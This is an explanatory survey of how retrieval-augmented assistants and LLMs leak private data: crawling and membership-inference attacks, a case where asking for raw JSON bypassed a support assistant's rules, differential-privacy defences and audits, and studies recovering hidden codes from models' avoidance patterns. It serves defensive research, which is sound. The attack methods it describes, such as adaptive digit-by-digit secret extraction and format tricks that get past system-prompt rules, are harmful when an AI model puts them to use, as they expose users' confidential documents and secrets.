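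Yao and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on four collections of 1,000 documents with four different models, again with ten documents per query. In 1,000 queries, RAGCrawler's questions caused the system to retrieve 66.8% of the documents on average, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief. GPT-4o mini refused RAG-Thief's queries so consistently that RAG-Thief's coverage was zero, while RAGCrawler's was 46.5% to 79.9%, depending on the collection.

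The next table shows how many queries RAGCrawler needed to reach each level of coverage when the assistant ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The first row comes from the formula for random retrieval.

| Collection | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, if each query fetched ten documents at random | 70 | 121 | 231 |
| Patients' exchanges with doctors | 209 | 568 | 2,434 |
| Consumer health articles | 200 | 595 | 1,753 |
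| Computer science papers | 457 | 1,163 | 3,330 |
| COVID-19 papers | 1,107 | 4,040 | more than 5,000 |

Where the attack reached 90%, it needed roughly three to four times as many queries as it did to reach 70%. A limit of a few hundred queries per customer would therefore protect a good part of a collection, provided customers can't open more accounts. It would not protect an individual document that is easy to find.

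Coverage also overstates what the adversary learns. A document counts as covered once the system places it in the context, even if the answer uses one sentence of it or none. To measure how much had leaked, Yao and colleagues built substitute assistants from the stolen answers and gave them questions about three of the collections. The substitutes answered between 38% and 53% of the questions, and their answers shared fairly little wording with the originals (ROUGE-L scores were about 0.23). IKEA had covered 51% of the computer science papers, but the substitute built from the answers it collected answered less than 2% of the questions.

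These attacks are hard to detect by examining one question at a time. Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge the intent of each query, and it flagged 1.07% of RAGCrawler's queries as suspicious. When another model rewrote each question to remove any hostile intent, average coverage rose from 69% to 74%, apparently because clearer questions fetched more varied documents. A detector that links similar queries, as AdvGuard does, may also miss RAGCrawler, because it discards any question too similar to an earlier one.

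An adversary who reads only ordinary answers still has to separate private facts from general knowledge. If Lena's assistant mentions that alarm codes usually have four digits, that fact probably comes from the model's training. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* compares the assistant's answers with those of a standard model without access to the documents, and trains a classifier to mark the private passages. It reports over 90% accuracy when the collection covers a single field.

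### Testing for one document

In membership inference, the adversary already has a document and tries to find out whether it is in the collection. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) points out that confirming the presence of a particular patient's record or contract can be a breach in itself. For instance, someone with a copy of Karl's letter to a doctor could find out whether an addiction clinic has it on file.

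The simplest test is to ask the assistant directly whether a document is in its context, but a developer can forbid it to answer. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes another test, which hides some of the document's words and has the model fill them in. A model with the document in its context should do this much better than one without it.

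*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses natural-looking questions. Each query begins with a short description of the document's subject, so that the search will fetch the document if it is there. It ends with a question that only someone with the document could answer accurately, such as whether a patient's pain began before or after they moved house.

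A few such questions can show whether the model has access to the letter. If a model without the letter would guess each yes-or-no answer correctly half the time, it would get five out of five right only about 3% of the time. The test can still give the wrong result when another document contains the same facts, such as an email that quotes Karl's letter.

Membership tests reveal less than extraction, because the adversary must already suspect which document is there. But five questions are far below any realistic rate limit and give a detector very little evidence. Adding noise to hide the influence of any single document would limit these tests but reduce accuracy somewhat.

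### A support assistant that answered in JSON

In November 2026, the security company Quarkslab published *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026), which describes an attack of more than 200 attempts on a customer's unreleased support assistant. The first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself, some openly and some inside legitimate questions or fake error reports, and all failed.

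The team then stopped asking for information about the assistant and asked for a format. JSON is a way of writing structured data that programs use to exchange information. When a user asked about an insurance claim, the assistant normally replied in prose. When the same question came with a demand for raw JSON, the reply could contain the data behind the answer. (The insurer in the published examples is invented, because Quarkslab reproduced the weakness in a mock system to protect its customer.)

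The first such request failed, but the second, attempt 131, produced a leak. The assistant went on to disclose retrieved documents with their labels, the output of its safety classifier and the tools it could use. A small script then collected the document store one subject at a time, including internal procedures written for support staff, but the system prompt never leaked.

According to El Yadini, this worked because a rule in the system prompt applies to the question and not the answer. A support assistant should accept a question about a claim, so a ban on questions about the assistant didn't apply, even though the answer contained the material the ban was meant to protect. A few months earlier, requests for YAML had bypassed the protections on system prompts in the same way.

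El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only defense that works. A program that checks replies for internal labels and raw data would have stopped this leak, however the user phrased the request. But filtering is weaker as a general remedy, because SECRET got past an output filter just by putting spaces between letters. A filter also has no reason to block the answers RAGCrawler collects, since each is a correct reply to a reasonable question.

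### Checking permissions before the search

The support assistant could disclose staff procedures to a customer only because the system searched them when answering the customer's question. A stronger defence is to check each user's permissions first and search only the documents that user may read. Other documents never enter the context, so no wording, output format or number of queries can make the model repeat them.

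A rule telling the model who may see what is much weaker than a permission check before the search. The models in Otroshi Shahreza's tests had such a rule and still revealed facts about other people. A permission check would have limited the context to the logged-in user's files.

The check has to use the access rights of the person asking. Lena is allowed to read all her own mail, so if her assistant searches it with her rights when a stranger writes to it, the alarm code passes the check.

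The order of retrieval and permission checks also matters. Suppose a system fetches the ten closest documents and then removes those the user may not read. An employee who asks about a secret merger might get no documents because all ten were forbidden, while a question about a merger that doesn't exist would return ten harmless ones. The employee could infer from the difference that the merger is real. The result should depend only on what the user may see, as a simulatable auditor's refusals do.

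Even a correct check on what each user may read doesn't stop a user from copying all of it. In Yao and colleagues' work, the adversary is an ordinary customer whom the company allows to ask about any document, but not to copy the collection and open a rival service. The check also doesn't help if someone has pasted the alarm code into a document that the whole office can read.

Permissions also work poorly for people who may see totals but not individual records, like the administrators in Denning and Schlörer's hospital. An assistant can't work out a firm's total salary from ten retrieved records, so it would have to query the database and report the result. If it reports exact totals for any group the user describes, the user can subtract one total from another to find an individual's salary, as with the databases of the 1970s, even though each request is permitted.

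The hardest documents to protect are those that an assistant must follow but not reveal, such as the support staff's procedures or the bicycle shop's refund limit. The assistant can't apply them if the permission check withholds them, but letting them through puts the secret back in the model's context.

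## Differential privacy for text in the context, 2023 to 2026

Differential privacy can protect documents that the assistant needs for its answer, which a permission check can't do. The documents go into the context, but the system randomizes its output enough that no single document can change it much. A database does this by adding noise to a count. A language model returns words, so the system first has to turn the model's answers into something it can count.

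### A noisy vote

*Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) does this for models that learn a task from examples in their context. Suppose the bicycle shop's assistant sorts new messages into complaints and enquiries, using 40 old messages that staff have labelled, including Karl's. The system splits the 40 messages into ten groups of four. For each new message, it runs the model once with each group in the context and counts the answers for each label. It then adds random noise to both counts and returns the label with the higher total.

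Karl's message is in only one group, so it can affect only one vote. If eight groups answer "complaint" and two answer "enquiry", replacing Karl's message with another could at most change the result to 7 to 3 or 9 to 1. The noise has to hide a change of that size. The table shows how much noise this takes when δ is one in 100,000, and how often the noise then reverses the vote.

| ε | Standard deviation of the noise on each count | How often an 8–2 vote comes out the wrong way |
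|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.85 | about once in 3 million votes |
| 2 | 2.8 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 34% |

*SnapAudit* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) gives the noise figure for ε = 8, and *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (Koskela, Kulkarni and Zumot, 2025) gives the one for ε = 0.5. Koskela and colleagues also used ten groups of four examples. On one of their two sorting tasks, accuracy fell as ε approached 0.5, where the noise is as large as the number of votes.

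Using more groups would help. Karl's message would still affect only one vote, so the noise could stay at 10. If 100 groups voted 80 to 20, that noise would reverse the result only about once in 90,000 rounds of voting. But the model would have to run 100 times for each new message.

Every new message draws on the same 40 examples, so the privacy losses add up. To sort 100 messages with a total ε of 8, the system must add ten times as much noise to each vote as it would for one message, and an 8–2 vote then gives the wrong result 31% of the time.

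Wu, Panda and colleagues choose the examples for each query at random. This reduces the privacy loss because the system often leaves Karl's message out, but the chosen examples may have little to do with the new message. Koskela and colleagues instead choose the examples most similar to the new message. Their system keeps a separate privacy budget for each example and stops using the example when its budget runs out. This approach improved accuracy considerably.

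Their description of the problem assumes that each client sends one query and never returns, which would rule out every attack that combines answers. The privacy accounting doesn't depend on that assumption. It counts each query against the examples it uses, whoever sends it, and allows queries to depend on earlier answers. But the experiments measured accuracy on 100 or 200 randomly chosen questions, and a client who kept asking about one subject would use up the relevant examples much sooner than random questions would.

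### Longer text, one token at a time

Voting works for labels, but answers generated from ten groups of documents will rarely be the same sentence. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore uses differential privacy to release the words that appear in the most answers, and the model writes a final answer from these keywords. This last step consumes no privacy budget because it doesn't use the documents again.

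Other methods make each token private as the model writes it. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, use the fact that a model gives every possible next token a score, and that a higher score makes the token more likely. For each token, their system takes four steps:

1. It computes the scores without any private documents.
2. It computes them again with each of B documents in the context, one document at a time.
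3. For each document, it calculates how far the scores moved and cuts off any movement larger than a limit C.
4. It averages these movements, adds the average to the scores from the first step, and draws a token at random according to the result.

One document can move the average by at most C/B. The random draw, which chatbots make anyway, does the work of the noise.

Every token reveals a little more about the documents, so the privacy loss grows with the length of the text. Vinod and colleagues measure this loss as TC²/(2B²τ²), which can be converted to ε. Here T is the number of tokens and τ is the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. For a 500-token text with ε = 10, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a temperature of 1, one document may move each score by about 0.07, which makes a token at most 16% more likely. For a 2,000-token text with the same settings, one document may move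 each score by only half as much.

Vinod and colleagues tested the method by having a small model write 1,000 imitation hospital notes from real ones, using each real note for only one imitation. They measured how closely the results resembled real notes with MAUVE, scored from 0 to 100. The model scored 69 without any private notes. At ε = 10, it scored 72 with seven notes per imitation and 75 with 31. At ε = 1, it scored 67 with seven notes, so the private notes no longer helped. Generating each token takes one run of the model per note, plus one run without notes.

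These scores measure the style and general content of a collection. They don't show that the method can pass on a fact found in only one note, and differential privacy is meant to prevent that.

### Many questions about the same documents

Retrieval is harder, because people usually ask a question to find a particular fact. *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses its privacy budget only for tokens that need the documents. A noisy test first checks whether groups of retrieved documents support the token that the model would have written without any documents. If they do, the system writes that token. Otherwise, the groups vote privately on the next token. At an ε of about 10, this method gave better answers than the same models without documents.

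That ε covers one answer. Zhang (2026) calculates in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of how such systems track privacy loss, that 100 answers at ε = 10 give a total ε of 1,000, and *ScoreShield* (2026) gives the same figure. Advanced composition greatly reduces the total when the loss per answer is small, but it doesn't help at ε = 10, because the drift term in its formula is at least as large as the simple sum once the ε per answer exceeds about 0.7.

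*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each document its own privacy budget instead. An answer uses a document's budget only if the document is relevant enough to pass a threshold, and the system stops using the document once its budget runs out. In the main tests, each document could be used for only one question, so the total privacy loss stayed at ε = 10 for 100 questions, and for 400 in one set of linked questions. In most of these tests, the models gave better answers than they did without documents. A method that adds up the privacy losses from separate answers would have needed an ε of more than 1,000 for similar accuracy.

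Documents that are relevant to more questions become unavailable sooner. By Zhang's calculation, a document relevant to 1% of questions has an even chance of still being available after about 70 questions, while one relevant to a quarter of questions will probably be unavailable after three. Someone who repeats a question may get a good answer the first time and worse ones afterwards, and other people who need the same documents may then get worse answers too.

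For linked questions, only 17.6% of the documents that the simpler version retrieved were among the 50 most relevant, compared with over 70% for unrelated questions. A second version, which uses part of the privacy budget to choose a suitable threshold for each question, raised the share for linked questions to 40.7%. The system can also reuse its old answers without further privacy loss.

A third approach uses the whole privacy budget before anyone asks a question. The operator makes a differentially private synthetic copy of the collection, and the assistant searches only that copy.

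| Approach | Total ε after 100 questions | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 for each answer | up to 1,000 | Some accuracy in each answer |
| ε = 10 for each document, used once | 10 | Documents that earlier questions used up |
| ε = 10 for a synthetic copy | 10, however many questions follow | Every detail missing from the copy |

All three protect individual documents rather than people. If a patient has 20 records in the collection, an ε of 10 per record guarantees only an ε of 200 for the patient. The guarantee also fails if the assistant displays its sources, because any document it displays must be in the collection.

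Even a total ε of 10 guarantees little privacy. Wu and colleagues tried the membership test from *Riddle Me This!* on their system, with 30 questions per document. Without protection, the attack scored a document from the collection higher than an outside document about 60% of the time. Protection reduced this to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. But Zhang calculates that ε = 10 would permit an attack that is right 99.995% of the time. The guarantee alone therefore didn't ensure the good result, which is evidence about this system and this attack. An ε of 10 is roughly where the methods start to be useful, but Zhang found no practical justification for choosing it in the papers surveyed.

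### Measuring the leak

Auditors look for the worst case by planting a record that is as easy to detect as possible. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) put a record containing a random string among the examples in half of their trials. They told the model to give one answer if the string was present and another if it wasn't, and they guessed from the output whether they had planted the record.

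Under the definition of differential privacy, the auditor's success rate implies a minimum value for ε. If the auditor says "present" in 90% of trials with the record and 10% of trials without it, the record makes that answer nine times as likely, so the system's true ε must be at least ln 9, or about 2.2 (ignoring δ). An audit can prove that a system leaks more than its operator promised, but a low result may only mean that the attack was weak.

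Choi and colleagues found that the measured leak grew with the promised ε but levelled off well below it. This is partly because the examples are split into groups, so the planted record affects only one vote among several and is hard to detect even without noise. With only one group, the measured leak matched the promised ε. Splitting by itself also reduced accuracy, because each run of the model sees fewer examples.

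They also audited defences that have no mathematical guarantee, including protective instructions from the 2024 capture-the-flag contest and a GPT-5 check for leaks. The check stopped requests to print the private examples, but the planted-record test still succeeded every time, because an answer that only signals whether a string is present contains nothing that looks like a leak.

Proving a large ε takes an enormous number of trials because the auditor has to measure very rare errors. Xia and colleagues made this practical by simulating the noise separately from the model runs. At temperature zero, a model gives almost the same answer each time, so they ran it 10,000 times for each voting or averaging test, saved the results and simulated the noise 400,000 times or more.

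They tested voting and, for longer answers, a method that averages the embeddings of the groups' replies, adds noise to the average, and returns the closest match from several replies written without private examples. The table compares the guaranteed ε with the leakage they measured from the output.

| Promised ε | Voting, corrected noise | Voting, original noise | Averaging, corrected noise | Averaging, original noise, one group |
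|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 7.88 | 7.90 | 5.61 | 12.96 |
| 16 | 15.06 | 17.30 | 10.97 | 25.22 |

For voting, the worst case is almost as bad as the theory allows, so an operator can't dismiss a high ε as too pessimistic. The gap that Choi and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to their smaller number of trials, as well as to the splitting.

Both original methods, from Wu, Panda and colleagues, failed to meet their stated privacy guarantees in some settings. The voting method used a standard noise formula that isn't valid for large ε. The averaging method underestimated how far one reply can move the average when there is only one group. Xia and colleagues also deliberately introduced a common programming mistake, passing the variance of the noise to a function that expects the standard deviation. At a stated ε of 8, the measured privacy loss rose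 to 9.6. At a small ε, the same mistake would add too much noise, so a test run only at small values would miss the violation.

### When the secret is the whole prompt

These methods hide one record among many. A system prompt has no other records to hide among, and the definition shows what follows. If the protected unit is the whole prompt, the guarantee has to hold for any two prompts P and P′ and any set S of possible replies:

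Pr[reply in S, given P] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reply in S, given P′]

Because P′ can be an empty prompt, the real prompt can make any kind of reply at most e^ε times as likely as it would be with no prompt. Suppose the bicycle shop's prompt tells the assistant to answer in Dutch, and that without a prompt the model would answer one in a million English messages in Dutch. The instruction can raise this rate to at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 1 and 2.2% at ε = 10.

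Decisions that depend on the refund limit have a similar ceiling. Suppose a customer asks for 60 euros. The assistant should approve the request if the limit is 90 euros and refuse it if the limit is 40, and the shop wants the right decision with probability at least p in both cases. With a limit of 40, the assistant then wrongly approves with probability at most 1 − p. The guarantee allows approval to be at most e^ε times as likely with a limit of 90, so

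p ≤ e^ε × (1 − p), which gives p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the assistant can be right at most 73% of the time. To be right 95% of the time, it needs an ε of at least 2.9 for a single decision. Under basic composition, a total budget of 1 split evenly over 100 decisions leaves 0.01 for each, and the assistant can then be right barely more than half the time.

The 40 example messages avoid this problem because the guarantee limits each message's influence separately. At ε = 0.5, replacing one message can change the odds of a reply by a factor of at most about 1.6. Replacing all 40 takes 40 such steps, which together allow a factor of nearly 500 million (again ignoring δ), so the collection can steer the model even though no single message can.

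Splitting the work into groups doesn't protect the prompt. If the shop gives the refund limit to only one group out of ten, the other nine will answer without it and outvote that group. If it gives the limit to all ten, changing the limit can change every vote.

*InvisibleInk* has the same difficulty when B is 1. In a 500-token reply at ε = 10, a single document can move each score by at most 0.07. A word with a 10% chance of coming next without the document would have at most an 11.4% chance with it. Vinod and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method falls back on the public model when the privacy budget or the number of documents is too small. The text stays fluent, but a shop that used the method for its system prompt would get an assistant that mostly ignores its instructions.

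### Ways round the problem

The shop could add noise to the limit once, before the assistant starts work. Suppose this turns 40 euros into 43. The assistant sees only the new number, so its replies use up no more of the privacy budget, however many customers ask, and the original limit stays uncertain. But customers want to know how much the assistant will refund, which is now 43 euros, and they can still find that out in about seven questions.

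*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) marks the sensitive words and protects only those. For every token, it runs the model once with the marked words and once without them, mixes the two lists of probabilities, and draws the next token from the mixture. The version with the marked words gets as much weight as the privacy limit permits. The unmarked text can influence the reply freely.

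They used the method to paraphrase court judgments in which people had marked names, dates and other personal details by hand. An attacker who saw the paraphrase then had to pick the right detail from five candidates.

| Method | Perplexity (lower is better) | Attacker's success (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.03 | 63% |
| Marked words removed | 1.46 | 28% |
| *DP-Fusion*, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
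| *DP-Fusion*, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |

Perplexity here measures how well the method's word probabilities predict the original text. By this measure, the method is hardly better than deleting the marked words. When a model was used to judge which text retained more information, it chose the method's loosest setting over deletion in 56% of comparisons and the strictest setting in 45%. Thareja and colleagues expect a larger benefit when a text contains more sensitive words, and found one on a set of medical texts.

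The formal guarantee is weak. For texts of up to 900 tokens, ε was between 16 and 66, and even an ε of 16 allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million. The guarantee also covers only the words marked as sensitive. An automatic tool missed 3.9% of the sensitive passages in these judgments, and unmarked words can still reveal what the marking was meant to hide. For example, "she" reveals the sex of a person whose name the system has hidden.

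Marking only the number 40 in the shop's prompt would let the instruction to write in Dutch work normally. But refund decisions depend on that number, so the ceiling on p still applies to them. No reply to a stranger needs Lena's alarm code, so marking it would protect it without making the answers worse, but deleting it would also do this and leave nothing to leak. The method is useful mainly for passages that should influence a reply a little, which excludes a refund limit because it has to determine the reply.

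### Does the guarantee suit language?

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, attribute such difficulties to language itself, which they argue has no natural unit to protect. They consider users who want to hide their own messages from the company that runs the model, so the noise is added to the message instead of the reply, but the problem of choosing a unit is the same. Protecting a whole conversation takes so much noise that the result is useless, while protecting single words hides little because the surrounding text often reveals them.

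They also see a problem in deciding which texts count as similar. If a system replaces the name of a medicine with that of a similar one, a reader can't be sure which medicine the user takes but can still guess the illness. Systems usually measure similarity by the distance between embeddings, which doesn't always match similarity of meaning. None of the 11 privacy tools for chatbot users that Ganesh and colleagues examined relied on differential privacy, although many research papers use it.

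They discuss the objection that an imperfect general method is better than none, and reply that it can be worse because people who feel protected may share more. Another objection is that the field is young and will develop more specialised methods. They answer that companies are already selling general ones. Both objections concern the search for one method for every use, and neither supplies the missing unit.

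The work on retrieval suggests a more direct reply, which is that an operator doesn't need a natural unit of language if the collection already comes in units that matter to people. Koga and colleagues assume that each document belongs to one person, but note that an operator can treat several records from the same person as one unit, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. In a survey also from October 2026, Zhang asks researchers to state which unit they protect, how many queries the budget covers and what the user can see. Protecting each person's records as a unit is practical for a hospital that knows which records belong to which patient. It is much harder for Lena's mailbox, where messages from several people can contain the same alarm code.

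## How a model gives away a secret by avoiding it, 2026

If an assistant has Lena's alarm code in its context and never writes it, someone who reads enough replies may notice that one number never comes up. In a study released in August 2026 and revised in November, Fairoze and colleagues reconstructed secret numbers from a model's answers to harmless requests.

### The guessing game

In the game, one side places a secret number in a model's context. The adversary sends a limited number of requests, reads the text of the replies and guesses each digit. A blind guess at a digit would be right one time in ten.

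The adversary has already tested invented secrets on the same public model, so it has thousands of replies for which it knows the secret. It uses them to train a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret from replies. A secret affects different models' replies in different ways, so each decoder learns the patterns of one model.

Fairoze and colleagues tested eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They put a secret code in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal, hint at or encode it. The codes were random numbers of one, two, four or eight digits, with 1,000 drawn for each length. For each code, the researchers collected ten replies to each of 18 requests. Some requests were for lists of random numbers with as many digits as the code, and others were for a recipe, a trivia quiz or a short creative paragraph. The researchers used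 a tenth of the codes as the test set.

The researchers first checked whether the models would state the secret when asked directly. They tried five requests with four secrets on each of the eight models, and none of the 160 queries worked. This is a light test, and GPT-5.4, one of the eight, revealed a protected code when Serpa and colleagues used a more persistent attacker.

### From one digit to eight

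| Length of secret | Best result | Models | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | Every secret recovered | Six of the eight | 10% |
| Two digits | Every secret recovered | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| Four digits | 82% of secrets recovered | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01% |
| Eight digits | 41% of digits right | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |

When the researchers trained the same decoders on replies with shuffled secrets, the decoders did hardly better than guessing, so the original replies carried information about the secret.

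The 82% came from an adaptive attack. To find Lena's code, 4831, the adversary would first ask for 100 random four-digit numbers, and the decoder would predict the first digit. The adversary would then ask for 100 numbers that start with 4, then for numbers that start with 48, and so on. Four requests are enough because each reply reveals more than a yes-or-no answer would. By the earlier bound on the number of queries, the four replies must leak at least 2.5 bits each on average.

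With fixed requests, the decoders recovered only 44% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive attack recovered 23%, compared with 44% for fixed requests. Each adaptive request builds on the digits already predicted, so one early mistake spoils the later predictions.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked much less than the other models. Fairoze and colleagues write that neither exceeded chance at four digits or more. But they report that decoders got the first digit of an eight-digit secret right more than 30% of the time on every model except GPT-5.4 nano, so Grok 4.1 Fast evidently leaked something.

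The first-digit figure for GPT-5.4 nano was 19%, which may be luck. For every model and length, the researchers report the result from whichever request, decoder and number of replies worked best. On a test of 100 secrets, the best of 100 random guessers would probably get at least 18 first digits right. Luck can't explain a score of 82% or 100%, but it makes the small leaks hard to interpret.

The perfect scores on short secrets are also limited because every one- and two-digit secret in the test had appeared in training. A real adversary can train on all of them too, since there are only 100 two-digit numbers. In a harder test, the researchers kept ten numbers out of the training data and put other numbers in the context beside the secret. The decoders recovered 54% of the secrets on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38% on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also tested the adaptive attack on four-digit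 codes that were not in its decoder's training data.

Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while creative and conversational requests revealed nothing measurable about two-digit secrets. Lena's assistant would rarely have a good reason to write 100 random numbers for a stranger.

The decoder predicts a fixed number of digits, so the adversary has to know the secret's length. The adversary pays for practice only once per model, and the same decoder then works against anyone who uses that model. For two-digit secrets, 10,000 practice requests cost $134 on Claude Opus 4.6 and about $7 on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The 200,000 requests for the adaptive attack on four-digit codes cost about $5,000 on Claude Opus 4.6.

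### What a missing number reveals

Fairoze and colleagues propose that the leak comes from suppression, a model's systematic avoidance of the value it was told to protect. Suppose a model lists random numbers from 00 to 99 and never writes its secret, but picks evenly among the other 99. Each number on the list rules out one candidate, because the secret can't be there. After n numbers, the expected count of wrong candidates that have not yet appeared is

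99 × (98/99)ⁿ

| Numbers listed | Wrong candidates left |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36 |
| 200 | 13 |
| 460 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

After the model has listed 460 numbers, about two candidates remain, including the secret. After 1,000, the secret is almost always the only one left. At 20 numbers per reply, that takes 50 replies, and the model follows the instruction in every one. For a one-digit secret, a single list of 50 random digits is usually enough.

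Real models are less strict. The researchers define suppression as

1 − (how often the model writes the secret / how often it would by chance)

so a score of 1 means that the secret never appears. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63, which means that it wrote the secret at 37% of the chance rate. If it otherwise picked evenly, an adversary who guessed the rarest number would need about 4,000 numbers to be right 97% of the time. All the standard requests for two-digit numbers together, with ten replies each, gave the decoders only about 1,000.

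The decoders must therefore have used more than a count of missing numbers, and they probably drew on the model's habits. Language models, like people, have favourites when asked for a random number. If a model puts 47 in nearly every list, two lists without it are already a strong hint, while the absence of a number it hardly ever picks is weak evidence. A decoder trained on that model can learn which numbers it favours.

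The model must also change how often it writes numbers that resemble the secret, because avoiding only the exact secret can't explain how the adaptive attack finds a first digit. If a model avoided only 4831, the share of its four-digit numbers that start with 4 would fall from 10% to 9.99%, a change too small to detect in a list of 100. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best decoder identified the first digit of an eight-digit secret every time.

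### Evidence for suppression, and against it

If suppression causes the leak, models that suppress more should leak more. Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between models that leak a lot and models that barely leak. Among the three leakiest, it fell to 0.50, but three models are too few for that figure to be meaningful. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret more than Claude Opus 4.6 did (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less.

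When the context held several numbers of the same length, the decoder found the protected one far more often than chance, but the others no more often than chance. The decoder had learned to detect the protected number, so this alone doesn't prove that the others were safe. But the models' output also suggests that the leak is specific to the protected number. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that number between 2 and 11 times less often than the others, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never wrote it.

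The wording of the instruction also mattered. Fairoze and colleagues trained decoders on replies given under the standard instruction and tested them on replies given under other wordings. The table shows the share of digits the decoders got right in two-digit secrets.

| Model | "Keep it private" | Standard instruction | Long formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% | 43% | 64% |
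| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 42% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24% | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 70% | 68% |

(A score below 10% probably means no leak. The ten test numbers were not in the training data, so a decoder with nothing to go on will tend to guess digits that are rarer in the test.)

On Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the number was easier to recover when the prompt protected it more forcefully. The long policy gave higher scores than the standard instruction, which is especially strong evidence because the decoders were trained on the standard instruction. The low scores under the short wording are weaker evidence, since a decoder trained on that wording might have found more. The test included only ten secrets.

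Lena's message says "Keep it to yourself", which is close to the short wording, and her code is in a mailbox with many other numbers. The researchers tested a similar case by placing a two-digit secret in a memory file with six other numbers. The recovery rate fell to 3% on Claude Opus 4.6 and to about the level of chance on GPT-5.4, but stayed at 60% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets in the same setting, the rate was only about 1% even on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though that is still over a hundred times better than guessing.

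Training seems to increase the leak. The researchers tested OLMo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. A two-digit secret holds 6.64 bits of information. After reading the replies, the decoder had 2.91 bits of uncertainty left for the earliest version and 1.37 for the last. The researchers conclude that better instruction-following makes models leak more. But the earliest version already gave away more than half of the information before it had learned to follow instructions. It may have been repeating numbers from its context rather than avoiding the secret.

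Avoidance explains why some models leak much more than others, but another result shows that it can't be the only cause. The researchers sent the models 178 requests from real chat users, with a one-digit secret in the context, and deleted every digit from the replies. A decoder that compared embeddings of the remaining text still identified the secret 61% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On GPT-5.4, reply length was the best clue. The secret evidently affects a reply's length and style too, at least when there are only ten possible secrets and the decoder has been trained on all of them.

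### Stored memories

Many assistants save facts about their users and add them to the context of later conversations. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models keep such facts out of messages where they don't belong. The model is given invented users, with an average of 147 stored facts each, and tasks such as writing to a landlord or an employer. A second model reads each message and decides which facts it reveals.

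Even by this measure, leaks built up with use. GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran every task five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts each time.

A judge of this kind finds only what the text states or implies. Fairoze and colleagues put different selections of one invented person's memories in the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and trained a decoder to tell from the messages whether a given memory had been there. The table compares the decoder with a judge that looked for memories in the text.

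| | Trained decoder | Judge that reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" when the memory was in the context | 63.8% | 8.2% |
| Says "yes" when it was not | 31.9% | 2.4% |
| Advantage | 0.319 | 0.058 |

In one example, Claude wrote an email explaining a change in someone's productivity at work. The email mentioned four days of leave to attend court, which both methods detected. It didn't mention that the person had read two books about adoption, but the decoder correctly detected that this memory was in the context.

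The decoder's higher advantage comes with many false alarms. If a memory is in the context half the time, a "yes" from the decoder is right about two times in three. When the researchers adjusted the decoder to raise no more false alarms than the judge, it detected 14% of the memories that were present, while the judge detected 8.2%. The test was small, covering one person's profile on one model. An adversary also has to know which memory to look for, but an employer who already suspected that someone planned to adopt a child could learn a little from emails that never mention adoption.

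### Secret words in stories

Fairoze and colleagues didn't test free-text secrets, such as a name or a plan. The closest independent study, *Can You Keep a Secret?*, came out three months earlier. Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and had them write a short story. A guesser then saw two stories with different secret words and had to match a given word to its story.

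None of the stories contained its secret word, but the guesser was still right 64% to 79% of the time on five of seven models, where chance is 50%. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When the guesser had to name the word, it succeeded within 20 guesses for 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6.

Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid any theme or image associated with the word. For six of the seven models, the guesser's score fell well below chance. With GPT-5.4, it fell to 9%, so an adversary who reversed every answer would be right 91% of the time. Asked to hide "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes plates and drives at over 90 miles an hour.

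Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed most clearly how a missing item can reveal a secret. When told to avoid the secret word, it set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse for every secret except "lighthouse". For that secret, it wrote about a hospital waiting room. One hospital story reveals nothing by itself, but a reader who knows that the model usually writes about lighthouses could work out the word.

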